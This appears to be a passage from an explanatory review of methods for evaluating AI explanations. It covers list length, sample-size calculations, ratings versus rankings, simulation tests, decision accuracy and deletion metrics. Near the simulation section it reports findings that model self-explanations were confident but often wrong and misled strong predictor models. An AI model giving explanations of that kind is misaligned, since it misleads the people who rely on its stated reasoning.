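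If people prefer an explanation with six features to one with three when both have the same total points, the number of features is affecting their choice. A tie would be harder to interpret, because people might be adding up the points, or some might be counting features while others average the points. The researchers would need more choices from each person to distinguish these possibilities.

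The experiment could also fail because people don't read the lists. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction in an AI system's explanation, and 87 per cent of the participants who saw that explanation didn't follow the instruction. In 44.8 per cent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The first figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants generally took almost twice as long when the AI disagreed with them. Still, a person who skims a list can easily mistake a duplicate for a new reason, so researchers should record reading times and check afterwards what participants remember.

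### How many choices are enough

Suppose the longer list's true win rate is 57 per cent. The number of independent choices needed to distinguish this from 50 per cent is approximately

n = 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.07² = 400

Here 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when both lists are equally likely to win, and 0.07 is the difference to detect. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent significance threshold and 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Detecting a win rate of 52 per cent would take 4,900 choices.

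Choices by the same person are not fully independent. If their correlation is 0.05, three choices per person for each comparison provide about 10 per cent less information than the same number of independent choices, so the experiment needs 440 choices per comparison, or 147 people. Only half of the participants can check the scoring table, so the experiment needs about 300 people in all.

That would be enough to detect a seven-point effect in either half, but not to show that the halves differ. Researchers need about 800 independent choices in each group to detect a seven-point difference between two win rates near 50 per cent.

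### Choosing between explanations or rating them separately

The result may depend on whether people see the lists separately or together. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters and judge headlines suggested by AI assistants. The assistants responded in 11 styles, some with an explanation and some without. Participants first rated responses separately on a five-point scale, then ranked groups of them by trustworthiness.

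The separate ratings of trust did not differ reliably between styles (p = 0.60), but most differences in the rankings were clear. For example, participants ranked responses with deliberately false explanations below those with ordinary ones, although they had not rated the false ones reliably lower.

Rankings may be better at detecting small preferences, but they force people to rank responses they consider almost equal. The ratings averaged close to 4 out of 5, which left little room for good explanations to score higher. Sharma and colleagues point out that people usually see one AI response at a time, so separate ratings may be a better guide to trust in everyday use.

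The researchers did not vary the number of reasons, so their study can't show whether a quantity effect would disappear in the same way. The feature-list experiment could test this by having another group rate each list separately.

### Predicting the model's output

Researchers can also test what people can do with an explanation instead of asking for their opinions of it. In forward simulation, people study explained examples and then predict the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an explanation of one output and predict what the model will do when the input changes.

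Hase and Bansal ran both tests with 32 students and measured their accuracy before and after they saw explanations. One of the five methods, Composite, combined the explanations from the other four. For data in tables, students rated Composite 5.1 out of 7, second to LIME at 5.4, but it raised their accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for LIME. For film reviews, Composite again had the second-highest rating, but its accuracy gain of 3.8 percentage points was too small to be reliable.

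This is close to a direct test of whether more explanation is more useful, but the estimates are uncertain by about ten points either way. Composite also combined different kinds of explanation, so it didn't isolate the effect of the number of items. Across all methods, the students' ratings did not reliably predict whether they would answer correctly.

Explanations can also raise confidence far more than accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

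The main weakness of prediction tests is that people may succeed without using the explanation. If a model usually gives the right answer, a person can predict its output by answering the question themselves. González and colleagues call this reliance on prior beliefs "belief bias". To test its influence, they compared a good question-answering model with a poor one trained to pick the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. They also added distractor sentences that mislead models but not people.

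The table shows how often participants predicted the model's answer. Both explanation methods measure how sensitive the answer is to each word. Integrated gradients measures this along a path from a reference input to the real one, while plain gradients uses only the real input.

| Model and passages | No explanation | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 79% | 84% |
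| Good model, distractors added | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Poor model, ordinary passages | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Poor model, distractors added | 12% | 72% | 63% |

Integrated gradients looked slightly better with the good model, whether or not the passages contained distractors, but plain gradients was clearly better with the poor model.

In a second experiment, participants used the explanations to decide which of two models was better. Both methods worked well when the choice was between the good model and the poor one. When the weaker model was of medium quality, people chose correctly 85 per cent of the time with plain gradients but only 52 per cent with integrated gradients, which is close to chance.

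The reversal is good evidence that a test on one accurate model can produce a misleading ranking. It doesn't show that plain gradients is more faithful, because integrated gradients may have highlighted words that the model used but that crowdworkers considered irrelevant. A study of list length should likewise include models whose mistakes people wouldn't expect. Hase and Bansal took a similar precaution by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs.

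Using language models instead of human participants makes prediction tests cheaper but adds other shortcuts. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that explanations changed these models' predictions only slightly, probably because the models mostly solved the task themselves. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring concept explanation revealed the hidden name. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that training a model to explain itself helped weak models predict its behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

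### Spotting errors and making decisions

In another test, people try to identify the model's mistakes. Researchers have to count false alarms as well as correct detections, since someone who rejects every output will catch every error. They also need a group that sees no explanations, because people may recognise a mistake from their own knowledge.

Decision accuracy measures how often people make the right final decision with the model's help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The three kinds of explanation were similar in length.

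Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. But people followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and the most persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase in the explanation groups came from cases where the AI was wrong, but this result needs confirmation.

The researchers did not vary the number of reasons, but the same measures would suit a study that did. If longer lists made people follow right and wrong predictions equally often, the lists would increase reliance without helping people judge when to rely on the model.

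Decision accuracy can't establish faithfulness, though, because real warning signs can help a loan officer even if the bank's model ignored them.

### Deleting the evidence

Deletion tests check whether the listed items affect the model. *ERASER* defines two scores, where P is the probability the model gives to its original output:

comprehensiveness = P(full input) − P(input without the listed items)

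sufficiency = P(full input) − P(listed items only)

A good list should have a high comprehensiveness score, because removing its items changes the model's output, and a low sufficiency score, because the items alone nearly reproduce that output.

The two tests can give different results even for lists of the same length. Suppose a bank's model starts with a 10 per cent probability of refusal. It adds 60 percentage points if the applicant has missed payments, high debt or both, and another 20 for a short employment history. An applicant with all three has a 90 per cent probability of refusal.

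| Listed item | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 90% | 0 | 70% | 0.2 |
| Short employment | 70% | 0.2 | 30% | 0.6 |

Comprehensiveness ranks short employment above missed payments, because high debt makes up for the missed payments when they are deleted. Sufficiency reverses that order. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures and a third can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the right measure depends on what the explanation claims, for example that the output depends on the listed items or that those items are enough to produce it.

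Deletion tests are also sensitive to quantity. An explanation that lists the entire input gets a perfect sufficiency score of zero, because the model's prediction stays the same when all of the input is kept. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that scores on normalised versions of both tests tended to improve as rationales grew longer, even when the importance scores were random. Researchers therefore have to control the number of items in these tests too.

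Deleting words can also leave text unlike anything in the model's training data, as *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes. The output may then change because the input is strange, even if the deleted words were unimportant.

The model's default answer can also distort the scores. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) describe a model that classified even an empty comment as free of personal attacks, so an empty rationale for that output seemed perfectly sufficient. They correct for this by comparing each score with the model's behaviour on an empty input.

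Carton and colleagues also propose removing random parts of a rationale and tracking how the scores change. If removing half of a list barely changes its sufficiency, the list probably contains redundant or irrelevant items. The items probably depend on one another if sufficiency falls sharply after a few deletions. Researchers could run this test before showing the lists to anyone, to help identify longer lists that are padded.
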